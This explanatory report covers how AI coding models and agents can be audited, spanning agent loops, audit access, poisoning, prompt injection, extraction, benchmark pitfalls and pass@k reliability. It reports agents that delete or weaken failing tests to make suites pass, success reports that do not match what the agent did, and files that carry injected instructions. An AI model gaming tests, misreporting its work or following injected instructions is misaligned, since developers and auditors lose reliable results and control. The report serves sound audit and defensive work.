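# Auditing AI models for safe and reliable use in software development

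## What is being audited when the subject is an AI coding model?

An AI coding model is a language model that people use to write, change, explain or review software. Some are general-purpose, such as the GPT and Claude series, while others, such as Meta's Code Llama, had extra training on code. Early tools completed the line a programmer was typing. Developers have since connected models to software that lets the models read files, run commands and use tools over many steps. This combination is usually called a coding agent. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can turn a request in plain English into a finished change to the software.

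An audit is a structured examination of a model or system against stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can rely on. An audit of a coding model could examine the model itself, the software around it, the code it produces, or how the developer built and tested the system, so its subject needs to be defined carefully.

### How a model writes code

A language model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. Software around the model turns the request into tokens, the model produces new tokens one at a time, and the software turns those back into text. Bolin, an OpenAI engineer, describes this process for the company's coding agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). Each new token is picked at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same request can produce different code on different runs.

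Training sets those probabilities. Most of the material is public code, according to Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). One collection, The Stack, held 6 terabytes of it in 358 programming languages in its first version. For models that generate code, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, describe the aim of training as making the negative log-likelihood small. In the usual notation this is

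L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and xₙ for the n-th of N tokens. The quantity falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that really came next. Nothing in the formula separates a safe line of code from an unsafe one. If a mistake is common in public code, training on that code teaches the mistake.

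Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the reward comes from unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code does its job. Other models wrote candidate tests, and a majority vote decided which ones to keep, without human labelling. Some tasks involved writing secure code and repairing vulnerabilities, but this kind of reward covers only what the tests check.

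### One bug, from request to patch

Suppose a small company runs a web shop. The shop's repository, the folder that holds its code and a record of past changes, contains a test that fails because an expired voucher still takes ten per cent off the price. A developer starts an agent and asks it to fix the bug.

The model produces only text, so it cannot open a file by itself. It relies on the scaffold, the software around it that supplies its instructions, tools and permissions and carries out its tool calls (OpenAI and Anthropic call this a harness). In Bolin's account, the model outputs either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The scaffold carries out any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model produces a final message. The steps below follow the sequence for failing tests in Anthropic's *How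 Claude Code works*, with the preparation and the hand-over added.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, the project's instruction file and the developer's request. A vague request leaves the model to guess whether the shop should reject an expired voucher or only warn the customer. The instruction file may contain rules that the developer has never read.
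2. The agent runs the tests and reads the error. Within the permissions it has, Claude Code can run any command that the developer could, so a careless one can delete files or reach a live database.
3. The agent searches the repository and reads the files that look relevant. It may pick the wrong ones. A file or web page may also hide instructions that the model then follows as if the developer had given them, which is prompt injection. In a long session the scaffold condenses the conversation to save space, and Anthropic warns that early instructions, say to leave the payment code alone, can get lost.
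4. The agent edits the code. The patch, as programmers call a proposed change, may be wrong. It may also be right about vouchers and open a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. It may call for a software package that does not exist, or repeat a password from the training data.
5. The agent runs the tests again. They pass if the code now handles the cases that somebody thought to test. They also pass if the agent has rewritten the test.
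6. The agent reports success and hands over the patch. The report is one more piece of model output and may not match what the agent did.

Coding gives an auditor more to examine than most uses of AI do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, cites the record of every changed line, the tests, the isolated environment and the ease of undoing a failed change, but still calls verification incomplete. Some actions cannot be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but Anthropic notes that no snapshot can undo an action on a remote database or a deployed service. Codex's sandbox limits what commands can access, but it applies only to the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Bolin writes that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

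How much of an agent's work a person sees in time to catch a flaw depends on how the developer uses the agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, defines six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a person accepts every suggested line, to L5, where the agent starts maintenance work unprompted. From L3 on, the agent executes actions, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine. At L4, the person reviews only the finished result. The same agent may work at L2 for one developer and at L4 for another, so an audit has to state the level of autonomy to define what is being audited.

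### Four activities that people confuse

To audit a model is to ask how it behaves across many tasks like the voucher bug, and whether that behaviour meets criteria set beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies. It distinguishes verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures or analyses properties, and uses "assessment" for work that includes either or both. It defines an audit as an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically through evidence to assure others that information is accurate or that standards are met.

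Auditing the code that a model wrote is a different job, in which the auditor reads the voucher patch and the shop's surrounding code. Jha and colleagues cite such an audit of 200 AI-written applications, more than 90% of which had at least one vulnerability. This is alarming for the applications, but it gives no error rate for any one model, because the result also depends on what people asked for and what they accepted. To learn about the models, Ji and colleagues gave five of them the same 67 prompts and checked all the answers with one tool.

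A company can also use a model to audit code. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that screens each change for vulnerabilities before it enters a repository. Just renaming a variable can change whether such a model flags the code as vulnerable, so the model needs to be audited too.

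Running a benchmark means testing a model on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. HumanEval, for instance, consists of 164 Python problems, and a solution counts if it works. Ji and colleagues object that popular benchmarks of this sort measure whether code functions but not whether it is secure. A benchmark score can serve as evidence in an audit, but by itself it doesn't set a standard for what is good enough or make anyone accountable for a conclusion.

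A benchmark score for an agent also mixes the effects of the model and the scaffold. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and found that the number of tools the model can call ranged from 0 to 37, and that there were seven different strategies for condensing a long conversation. Two agents built on the same model may therefore handle the voucher bug differently. Rombaut notes that some earlier comparisons gave each agent a different model, so nobody can tell whether the scaffold or the model made the difference.

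Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing a component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole. *AgentLens* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, is based on the same objection, that sending hostile prompts to a bare model is not enough to audit an agent that has tools, memory and access to outside services. Auditing the whole system avoids this error, but scaffolds change often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a whole system can become misleading within days or weeks. An audit of a coding agent has to name at least the model version, scaffold version, tools and permissions that the auditor examined.

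### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, for example by giving the agent a hundred broken repositories and collecting its patches. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and modify the model's weights and its internal activity while it writes a patch. With outside-the-box access, the auditor can see how the developer built and deployed the model, through materials such as training data, documentation, source code and internal test results.

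An auditor may have different kinds of access to different parts of the same agent. OpenAI publishes the source code of its Codex command-line scaffold, so anyone can see how it builds a prompt, but the model behind it may still be a black box. Rombaut's comparison had to exclude Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source code. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit.

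### Which properties an audit can check

Yang and colleagues reviewed 146 studies to find out what matters in a coding model besides the accuracy of its answers. (Their abstract announces seven properties and names six.)

| Property | Meaning in the review | Question about the voucher bug |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Consistent, correct results when the input changes slightly | Does a reworded request lead to a worse patch? |
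| Security | Resistance to malicious manipulation of the model | Did somebody plant training material that makes the model write a faulty check? |
| Privacy | Keeping back what nobody meant to disclose, such as training data, secrets in it and the model's parameters | Does the patch contain a stranger's password? |
| Explainability | People can understand how the model reached its output | Can the developer find out why the agent changed this line? |
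| Efficiency | The time, memory and energy that training and use consume | What does the fix cost to produce? |
| Usability | Ease of use and the effect on the user's productivity | Does the developer save time after checking the patch? |

Robustness had drawn the most research, with 27 papers, ahead of efficiency with 21, usability with 20, and privacy and security with 16 each. But only a few of the robustness studies had tested the large code-generating models of the day, and researchers had mostly tried out defences on small models, so these counts overstate how much was known about current systems.

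Audit proposals have adopted about half of the list. *Towards Trustworthy LLMs for Code* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) outlines DataTrust, a framework that pairs each property of a model with a quality of its training data, so that an auditor who finds vulnerable output can look for the vulnerable code behind it. DataTrust keeps robustness, security and privacy from the list and adds timeliness (whether the model recommends outdated libraries), copyright and fairness. It has no indicator for explainability, efficiency or usability. The framework was still a plan at that point, with a prototype to come.

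Dropping explainability is understandable, because Yang and colleagues found that different explanation techniques give inconsistent explanations, which leaves an auditor little basis for setting a standard. Usability depends heavily on the user, and the studies in the review disagreed on whether coding models raise productivity at all.

Efficiency appears again, with a different meaning, in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), which reviews research on the security, performance efficiency and maintainability of code written by models. There it means the running time and memory use of the finished program. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) likewise treats robustness as a trait of the generated program, which should tolerate odd inputs without crashing, and distinguishes it from security, the program's defence against attack. The meaning of "security" also varies, since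 Yang and colleagues are concerned with attacks on the model, and Wang and colleagues with vulnerable code that the model produces. A model that nobody has tampered with can still write a voucher check that is easy to bypass, so a report that calls a coding model "secure" needs to state whether it means the model itself or the code it writes.

The list also has a gap because it comes from studies of models that classified or wrote code. None of the six properties covers an agent that fixes the voucher bug but deletes a customer table along the way. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) argues more generally that agents go beyond earlier coding models in both scope and responsibility. Whether an agent stays within its task is now a separate property to check.

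### Where attackers come in

In November 2024, Ji and colleagues divided the security risks of AI-written code into three groups: models that produce insecure code, models that are themselves open to attack, and downstream effects, such as flawed AI code ending up in the training data of later models. This division suited a time when models mostly suggested code and people decided what to do with it. The report mentioned that a model with broad permissions gives attackers another way in, but classed this as an attack on the model. Two years later, Jha and colleagues listed twenty-one threats in nine classes, and in their analysis risk grows with the agent's authority. The downstream group was a poor fit for an audit of a single model, because examining one model cannot show what thousands of repositories will look like in five years.

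Three kinds of attack recur in the literature: poisoning, prompt injection and extraction. They differ in when they act and what they damage, which are two of the five dimensions that *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses to classify attacks. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy gives the properties at stake as availability, integrity and privacy. Poisoning comes earliest, perhaps months before the developer starts work. Somebody plants material in the training data, which damages the integrity of the model itself, so the harm can reach every customer. Prompt injection acts during the run, when the agent reads the project's files in steps 1 and 3. It leaves the weights untouched and corrupts only this job, but it also compromises privacy if the agent sends the shop's passwords elsewhere.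 Extraction also happens while the model is in use, but the attacker queries the model directly and needs no access to the shop. Training-data extraction, getting a model to reproduce material from its training, harms the people whose code or secrets the model memorised. Model extraction, copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, harms the owner, and Chen and colleagues point out that attackers can then use the copy as a white-box stand-in to prepare further attacks. An auditor who only watched the agent repair vouchers might catch an injection, but would miss extraction because it would happen in somebody else's session. The auditor would also miss a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that poisoning ties to a particular signal in the input, until that signal appeared.

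## What steps would an audit follow?

There is no standard procedure yet for auditing a coding model. The fullest outline comes from Brundage and colleagues, who wrote it for audits of the leading AI companies rather than for coding models in particular. Other authors add details that matter for code. Taken together, the proposals call for an auditor to specify the system and its version, state the claims and threats, choose criteria, gather and judge evidence, report the findings, and say when the conclusion expires.

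Suppose the company behind the agent that repaired the voucher bug claims that the agent never alters a test just to make it pass. An outside auditor has agreed to check the claim.

### From a claim to a conclusion

The auditor has to define exactly what "the agent" is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to confirm that the system they test is the one customers get, with the same configuration and context of use. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on language models and security, lists details to record about the model, including the version identifier, how and when the auditor accessed the model, the format of the prompts, the settings for choosing tokens and any processing of the output. For an open model, the list also includes the exact release and the level of quantisation, a way of storing weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on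 cheaper hardware.

The next step is to define the claim and the threats. Brundage and colleagues propose a contract that sets the audit's scope and objectives. They sort risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects, and altered tests belong under unintended behaviour. For threats, the most practical starting point is the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. It maps who can write to the material an agent reads, such as a stranger who files a bug report with the web shop, and what the agent can reach. An audit of the claim about tests might exclude the stranger, but Brundage and colleagues want the report to list and explain such exclusions. They warn that a narrow scope can let a company formally keep a commitment while serious risks go unexamined.

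The auditor chooses criteria before seeing any results. The criteria can draw on regulation, technical standards or the company's own commitments, though Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for the most capable AI systems. They recommend pre-registration, a scientific practice in which the investigator writes down the questions, metrics and criteria for success in advance. In the example, the auditor would decide how many repair tasks to run and whether loosening a check counts as altering a test. The company should not make these choices for the auditor.

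Brundage and colleagues ask that tests measure what they are supposed to measure and resemble real use. Five-line programs with one test each would not resemble real use. The auditor should test safeguards against strong attacks as well as ordinary requests. The company should promise not to look at the test material, keep it or train on it, and the auditor can add canary data, distinctive strings that later reveal whether a model has trained on the material. Brundage and colleagues also include loosely structured attempts to break the system, because a fixed procedure can miss a new kind of failure.

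The auditor has to judge the evidence as well as count passed tests, and records the reasoning so that another auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion. At set points, the company can correct factual errors and respond to preliminary findings, and the auditor records its responses. If the company refuses access to evidence, such as the logs of the agent's test runs, without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

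The report then states the scope, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, recommendations for repair, and the level of assurance, which shows how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the company's board the full report and letting the company publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The report should also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold.

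### DataTrust, a plan made for coding models

An audit of this kind could establish that the agent alters tests, but not why it does. To help find such causes, Wang and colleagues designed DataTrust, which pairs six properties of a model with qualities of its training data.

DataTrust would work in a loop, automatically inspecting the training data, then synthesising new test tasks and running the model on them. When the model failed a task, DataTrust would trace the failure to training examples that might have caused it, and use the result to refine the assumed connections between training data and failures. Suppose the voucher patch calls a function that the library's maintainers have withdrawn. Inspection might already have flagged old code containing that call, and tracing would indicate whether this code or something else had led the model to use it. If withdrawn functions kept appearing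 in patches although the training data held few of them, the assumed connection would need revision. The plan also includes a public arena with two leaderboards.

Tracing is the hardest part. One candidate method is the influence function, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Statisticians devised it to measure how sensitive an estimate is to small changes in the data, and Koh and Liang brought it into machine learning in 2017, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) recounts. In its usual form, the influence of a training example z on an output t is

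I(z, t) = −∇L(t; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

Here L and θ are the loss and the weights from the training formula, ∇L lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. If t is the faulty line and the value is strongly negative, counting z more heavily in training would make the faulty line more probable, so z may have contributed to the fault. Nobody can compute H⁻¹ exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it. The auditor also needs both the weights and the training data, which few outsiders get.

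DataTrust was an untested proposal when Wang and colleagues presented it at ICSE 2025, a leading software-engineering conference, in a track for new ideas and emerging results. They left open how to integrate tools, pool resources, and adopt methods such as influence functions, which they considered untested for code. They also left open how people would interact with the system.

Nobody appears to have built DataTrust as of December 2026, although later work is relevant to parts of the plan. The 2026 paper on influence functions applies them to code generation to try to identify suspect batches of prompts. *RepoMark* (2025) proposes a way to check whether a developer trained a model on a particular repository, which is a copyright concern. Neither paper is known to build on DataTrust.

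The closest continuation is *Bridging Generation and Training*, co-written by Chong Wang, who was first author on the DataTrust paper. It reviews 114 papers and groups the links they report between faults in training data and faults in generated code into 12 families. It does not cite DataTrust, but its findings allow a rough check of DataTrust's six pairs.

| Property in DataTrust | Related fault in training data | Evidence in *Bridging Generation and Training* |
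|---|---|---|
| Security | Vulnerable code | Ten papers; in one, GitHub's Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than corrected ones |
| Timeliness | Outdated library calls | One study found such calls in public repositories and then in models' completions |
| Privacy | Passwords and personal data | Models disclosed apparently real secrets, but researchers have not settled which training files they came from |
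| Copyright | Restricted code | One study documented cases of models reproducing licensed code |
| Fairness | Biased text | OpenAI's Codex wrote biased comments, but the GitHub comments used to train it did not show the same pattern |
| Robustness | Missing input checks | Two papers, both about the robustness of programs or their tests, not about whether the model answers consistently |

The link between training data and output is clearest for security and timeliness. The result on fairness counts against a simple pairing, since the bias probably came from elsewhere in the training data. Even where a connection exists, the effect of cleaning the data varies. In one study, removing training code with syntax errors lowered the share of invalid output only from 7.13% to 6.68%. In another, training on a hand-picked set of security repairs produced more secure and more correct code than training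 on an unfiltered set about 19 times as large. An auditor who finds vulnerable code in the training data therefore has a reason to test the model's output, but can't infer how bad that output will be.

Undisclosed training data is a more immediate obstacle. Evertz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-4's data only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". An outside auditor could not inspect this data or trace a fault to it.

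### Nine ways to spoil the evidence

Even with full access, an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a badly designed test. Evertz and colleagues looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers published at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances found. Two people reviewed each paper. Their agreement averaged 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so other reviewers might have counted somewhat differently.

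The table's middle columns give the number of papers with a pitfall throughout, and the total when partial and likely cases are also counted.

| Pitfall | Throughout | Including partial and likely cases | How it would spoil an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked data from the internet | 3 | 20 | Planted code enters the training data, and tests with ordinary requests miss its effect |
| Unchecked labels from a model | 8 | 15 | A model acts as judge and passes unsafe patches |
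| Data leakage | 15 | 47 | The agent has seen the test repairs before, and the auditor reports skill |
| Training on model-written data | 10 | at least 10 | The model inherits another model's errors, and tests written by that other model share its blind spots |
| Spurious correlations | 4 | 22 | The model gets the right answer from an irrelevant feature that real code lacks |
| Truncated input | 14 | 24 | The flaw lies in a part of the file that never reached the model |
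| Sensitivity to the prompt | 13 | 23 | One fixed wording flatters one model and handicaps another |
| Stand-in models | 14 | 34 | The auditor tests a small model and applies the conclusion to a large one |
| Unclear model version | 53 | 62 | Nobody can tell which system the conclusion covers |

Evertz and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much some of these problems matter. For leakage, they trained a small model to detect vulnerabilities and added a fifth of the test set to its training data. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of vulnerabilities found, rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then checked seven commercial and open models for signs of having been trained on one well-known vulnerability dataset. They gave the models the first half of 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions, and no model could complete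 any of them. The researchers call this strong evidence against leakage, but that may overstate it, because a model can benefit from training data that it can't reproduce.

Truncation was a serious problem for the models researchers used. Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that accepted at most 512 tokens. In three common datasets, 42% to 65% of vulnerable functions were longer than that. Current coding models accept far more text, so a single function rarely exceeds their limit. An agent can still lose information in a long session when the scaffold condenses the conversation, and an auditor who tests only short tasks would not notice.

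The experiment on model-written data is harder to interpret. The researchers trained a small coding model on its predecessor's output for ten generations and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the loss L. Perplexity rose and varied more from one generation to the next, so the code drifted away from what the first model would have predicted. The researchers did not test whether the later programs worked. The result is a reason to retest a model after its developer adds synthetic data, but it doesn't show how many more bugs to expect.

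A model can score well on a benchmark by relying on spurious correlations. Evertz and colleagues cite earlier work in which vulnerability-detection models scored highly even after researchers removed the code's structure, yet could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their repaired versions. An auditor can detect this problem by including both versions of each function in the test.

### Why a conclusion expires

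The most common pitfall is leaving the model version unclear, and even a good audit can go out of date when the version changes. Evertz and colleagues gave several models a secret key and told them to guard it, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the next version did so in 16.11%. Anyone who had audited the first version and relied on the product's name would have missed this more than threefold increase. For GPT-4o, the rate fell from 1.01% to 0.10% between versions.

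Failure rates can also depend on which copy of a model is tested. Code Llama failed in 18.21% of attempts at full precision and in 69.52% when stored with two bits per weight. At four bits, a copy from one source failed in 15.49% of attempts and a copy from another in 58.16%. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. An agent can also change through its scaffold, tools or permissions while the weights stay the same.

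Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and to define which changes require a new check. For the claim about tests, the auditor might limit the conclusion to one model version and one scaffold version, in a repository where the agent has permission to edit the tests. Once a condition no longer holds, the conclusion should lapse or be downgraded until somebody reviews it. Brundage and colleagues would also accept conclusions with a fixed expiry date. They cite information security and aviation, where certificates already remain valid only while the holder meets the requirements.

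How often auditors should repeat a check depends on how quickly the thing they are checking changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review of slow-changing matters, such as how a company responds to incidents, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change at any time.

There is no agreement yet on how much a model must change before an audit's conclusions no longer apply. Coding agents would almost never have a valid audit if every small update invalidated the last one, but counting only major releases might have missed the jump between the two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions. Brundage and colleagues leave the threshold open and warn auditors against overreacting. Auditors could repeat a short set of tests after every update to decide when a full audit is due.

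### What a buyer can check

The web shop rents its model, so it can't inspect the weights or the training data, and the provider decides when to update the model. OWASP concentrates on what such an organisation can control, which is mostly the agent's environment and the code the agent produces.

The most useful check is probably to read every file in a patch, including those unrelated to the request. According to OWASP, the most common review failure with coding agents is that reviewers look only for the change they asked for and miss edits to build scripts, dependency lists or unrelated tests. Some agents get a test suite to pass by deleting the failing test, weakening what it checks or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. The shop can set up an automatic warning for deleted tests, and a developer can add cases that the agent did not write, such as a voucher with a malformed date.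 OWASP gives no weight to passing tests if the same agent wrote both the tests and the patch.

New software packages need a separate check, because models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist and attackers register the invented names. OWASP advises looking up each package before installing it and being suspicious of any less than 30 days old. Models also suggest versions that were current during training but have since turned out to be vulnerable. Free tools such as npm audit compare a project's packages with lists of known vulnerabilities.

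Before running the agent, the shop can limit the damage a mistake could do. OWASP recommends an isolated environment, temporary credentials for the specific task and no network access unless the task needs it. The shop should review instruction files as it reviews code, since one altered line can change the agent's behavior in every later session. It should also save a copy of each outside tool's description and compare it with later versions, because a supplier can change a tool after the shop has approved it.

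The shop can find out what leaves its network by logging the agent's requests or routing them through a proxy, a program that records traffic. The traffic may include files the shop didn't expect to send. Developers often list confidential files in .gitignore, which keeps them out of the shared repository, but an agent reads files directly from the disk and can still send their contents to the provider.

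OWASP offers no figures on how well any of these checks work. The checks can stop a bad patch, but they don't measure how often the shop's agent produces one. To estimate that, the shop would have to keep a set of its own past bugs, run the agent on them several times and repeat the test after updates. OWASP advises recording the tool and model version behind each change, along with the developer who approved it. The shop can also use this record to check whether a published audit covers the version in use. It should note the dated version where the provider offers one, since vendors often update a model without changing its name, according to Evertz and colleagues.

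## Does the code work, and does it work every time?

Most published evidence about coding models comes from functional tests, which are programs that check whether code does what somebody asked for. A functional test for the voucher repair might put a shirt in the basket, apply a voucher that expired yesterday, and check that the customer still pays full price.

### From single functions to whole repositories

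Early benchmarks tested one function at a time. The problems in HumanEval, for instance, typically need fewer than 20 lines of Python. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses whole repositories. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task consists of a bug report or request and the repository as it stood before the project's developers addressed that report or request.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the benchmark scores models. To solve a task, a model must write a patch that passes every test, without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, so they catch a patch that breaks something else.

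Counting passed tests instead of solved tasks would produce a very different number. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code once on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened. It solved one task (20%), but its patches passed 80% of the tests on average. One failed patch passed all 644 tests of existing behaviour but failed both tests of the requested change, the same result as leaving the code unchanged. Five tasks are too few to rate the agent, and it could not run commands to check its own work. Still, the gap shows why an auditor has to check whether a percentage counts solved tasks or passed tests.

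Some newer benchmarks do give partial credit, with safeguards. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, present 100 tasks by engineers from the freelance network Toptal. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Each task has weighted criteria, and some also have "blockers" and "gates":

- score = 0, if a gate fails
- score = min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ), if a blocker fails
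- score = Σ wᵢcᵢ, otherwise

Here cᵢ is the patch's result on criterion i, from 0 to 1, wᵢ is the weight of that criterion, and κ is a cap below 1. For the voucher bug, rejecting expired vouchers could be a blocker with a cap of 0.6, so a patch that still accepted them could score at most 0.6, however tidy the rest of its code was. Leaving the existing tests unchanged could be a gate.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.3%, but only 26.6% of its runs earned full credit. A buyer who read the score as the share of jobs finished would overestimate that share by a factor of two and a half. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that were difficult for current models, so neither figure is a general success rate.

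### What passing tests leaves unproved

Even tests written for real projects can miss faults. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, takes its tests from such projects. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task in the benchmark. In 9.4% of all tasks, the problem they named most often was weak tests, which an incomplete fix could pass.

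Tests are weaker still when the model that writes the code also writes the tests. For *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code write new versions of ten standard Linux programs in C from their user documentation, without access to the original source code. In five stages, agents turned the documentation into a checklist and tests, designed the program, wrote it, audited it against the documentation and then audited its security. A person settled questions that the documentation left open.

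The new version of make, a program that builds other software from source code, passed every test the agents had written and went through more than 20 audit rounds. Even then, it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages, and fixing them took about another week. In less, a program for reading text files, the code accepted eleven command-line options and then ignored them. The problem went unnoticed through four audit rounds and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option.

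Shafique and colleagues compared the AI-written programs with the human-written originals by fuzzing them, or feeding them large amounts of random or mutated input to see whether they crashed or hung. One method used 4,280 random test cases, about 12 gigabytes in all. The other, a tool called AFL++, kept the inputs that reached new parts of the code and varied them further. The two methods exposed 24 distinct failures, 19 in the human-written programs and 5 in the AI-written ones. Three of the five came from libraries that both versions used.

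This is good evidence that a supervised agent can write sturdy programs. It doesn't show that the programs give the right answers, because fuzzing of this kind counts only crashes and hangs. The AI-written file-transfer program avoided one crash but silently discarded accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt. Shafique and colleagues also conclude that AI-written code is more prone to hangs, but this is based on few failures: 3 of 5 were hangs in the AI-written programs, against 4 of 19 in the originals. The model may also have learned from the original programs during training, although the researchers noticed no similarity in the code.

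A correct patch can come from a poor process. *AgentLens* covers 1,815 runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classes 10.7% of the passing runs as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, broke and re-repaired the same code, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. A lucky pass may still fix the voucher bug, but it gives an auditor less reason to expect the same result on another run.

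### Passing once and passing every time

The usual measure of success over repeated attempts is pass@k, which the paper that introduced HumanEval made standard in 2021. It estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent makes n independent attempts at a task and c of them pass, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance of drawing only failures.

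Suppose the agent attempts the voucher repair 10 times and 5 patches pass. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to draw three of the attempts, and C(5, 3) = 10 of them contain only failures. The chance that at least one of the three passes is therefore 1 − 10/120, or about 92%. The chance that all three pass is C(5, 3) / C(10, 3) = 10/120, or about 8%. For k attempts drawn from n, of which c passed, the chance that all k pass is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which researchers write as pass^k.

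The first number measures what the agent can do, and the second measures what it does reliably. Pass@3 is useful to a team that can run the agent three times and recognise a good patch, but of little use to one that accepts whatever the agent produces. For this reason, *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, leaves out pass@k and reports the share of tasks that an agent solves in all five runs.

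An average can't replace either measure. Suppose two agents attempt each task ten times. One solves half the tasks every time and fails the other half every time, while the other solves every task in five of its ten attempts. Both average 50%. If we choose a task at random and then three of its ten attempts, the chance that all three succeeded is 50% for the first agent but only about 8% for the second.

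Current models differ in just this way. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven of them five times on each task in October 2026.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
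| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 completed more of the tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra completed more of them on every attempt. The difference between their average scores is within the margin of error. The scores in the last column may be too high for some models, because Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash, though a customer would count such unfinished runs as failures.

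*SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on work other than fixing reported bugs, also shows this drop. Each model gets three attempts at each task, and models solve two to three times as many tasks at least once as they solve on all three attempts.

The formula also gives the wrong score if n is the number of unit tests in one attempt instead of the number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues describe implementations that make this mistake. An agent that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 tests gets a 1, though neither has solved its task. When the researchers simulated 240 attempts by three imaginary agents on ten tasks, the wrong calculation gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98 instead of 0 to 0.125. The simulation doesn't measure how common the error is. Jiang and colleagues were correcting their own framework, CodeBench, and they name no other benchmark that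 uses the faulty calculation.

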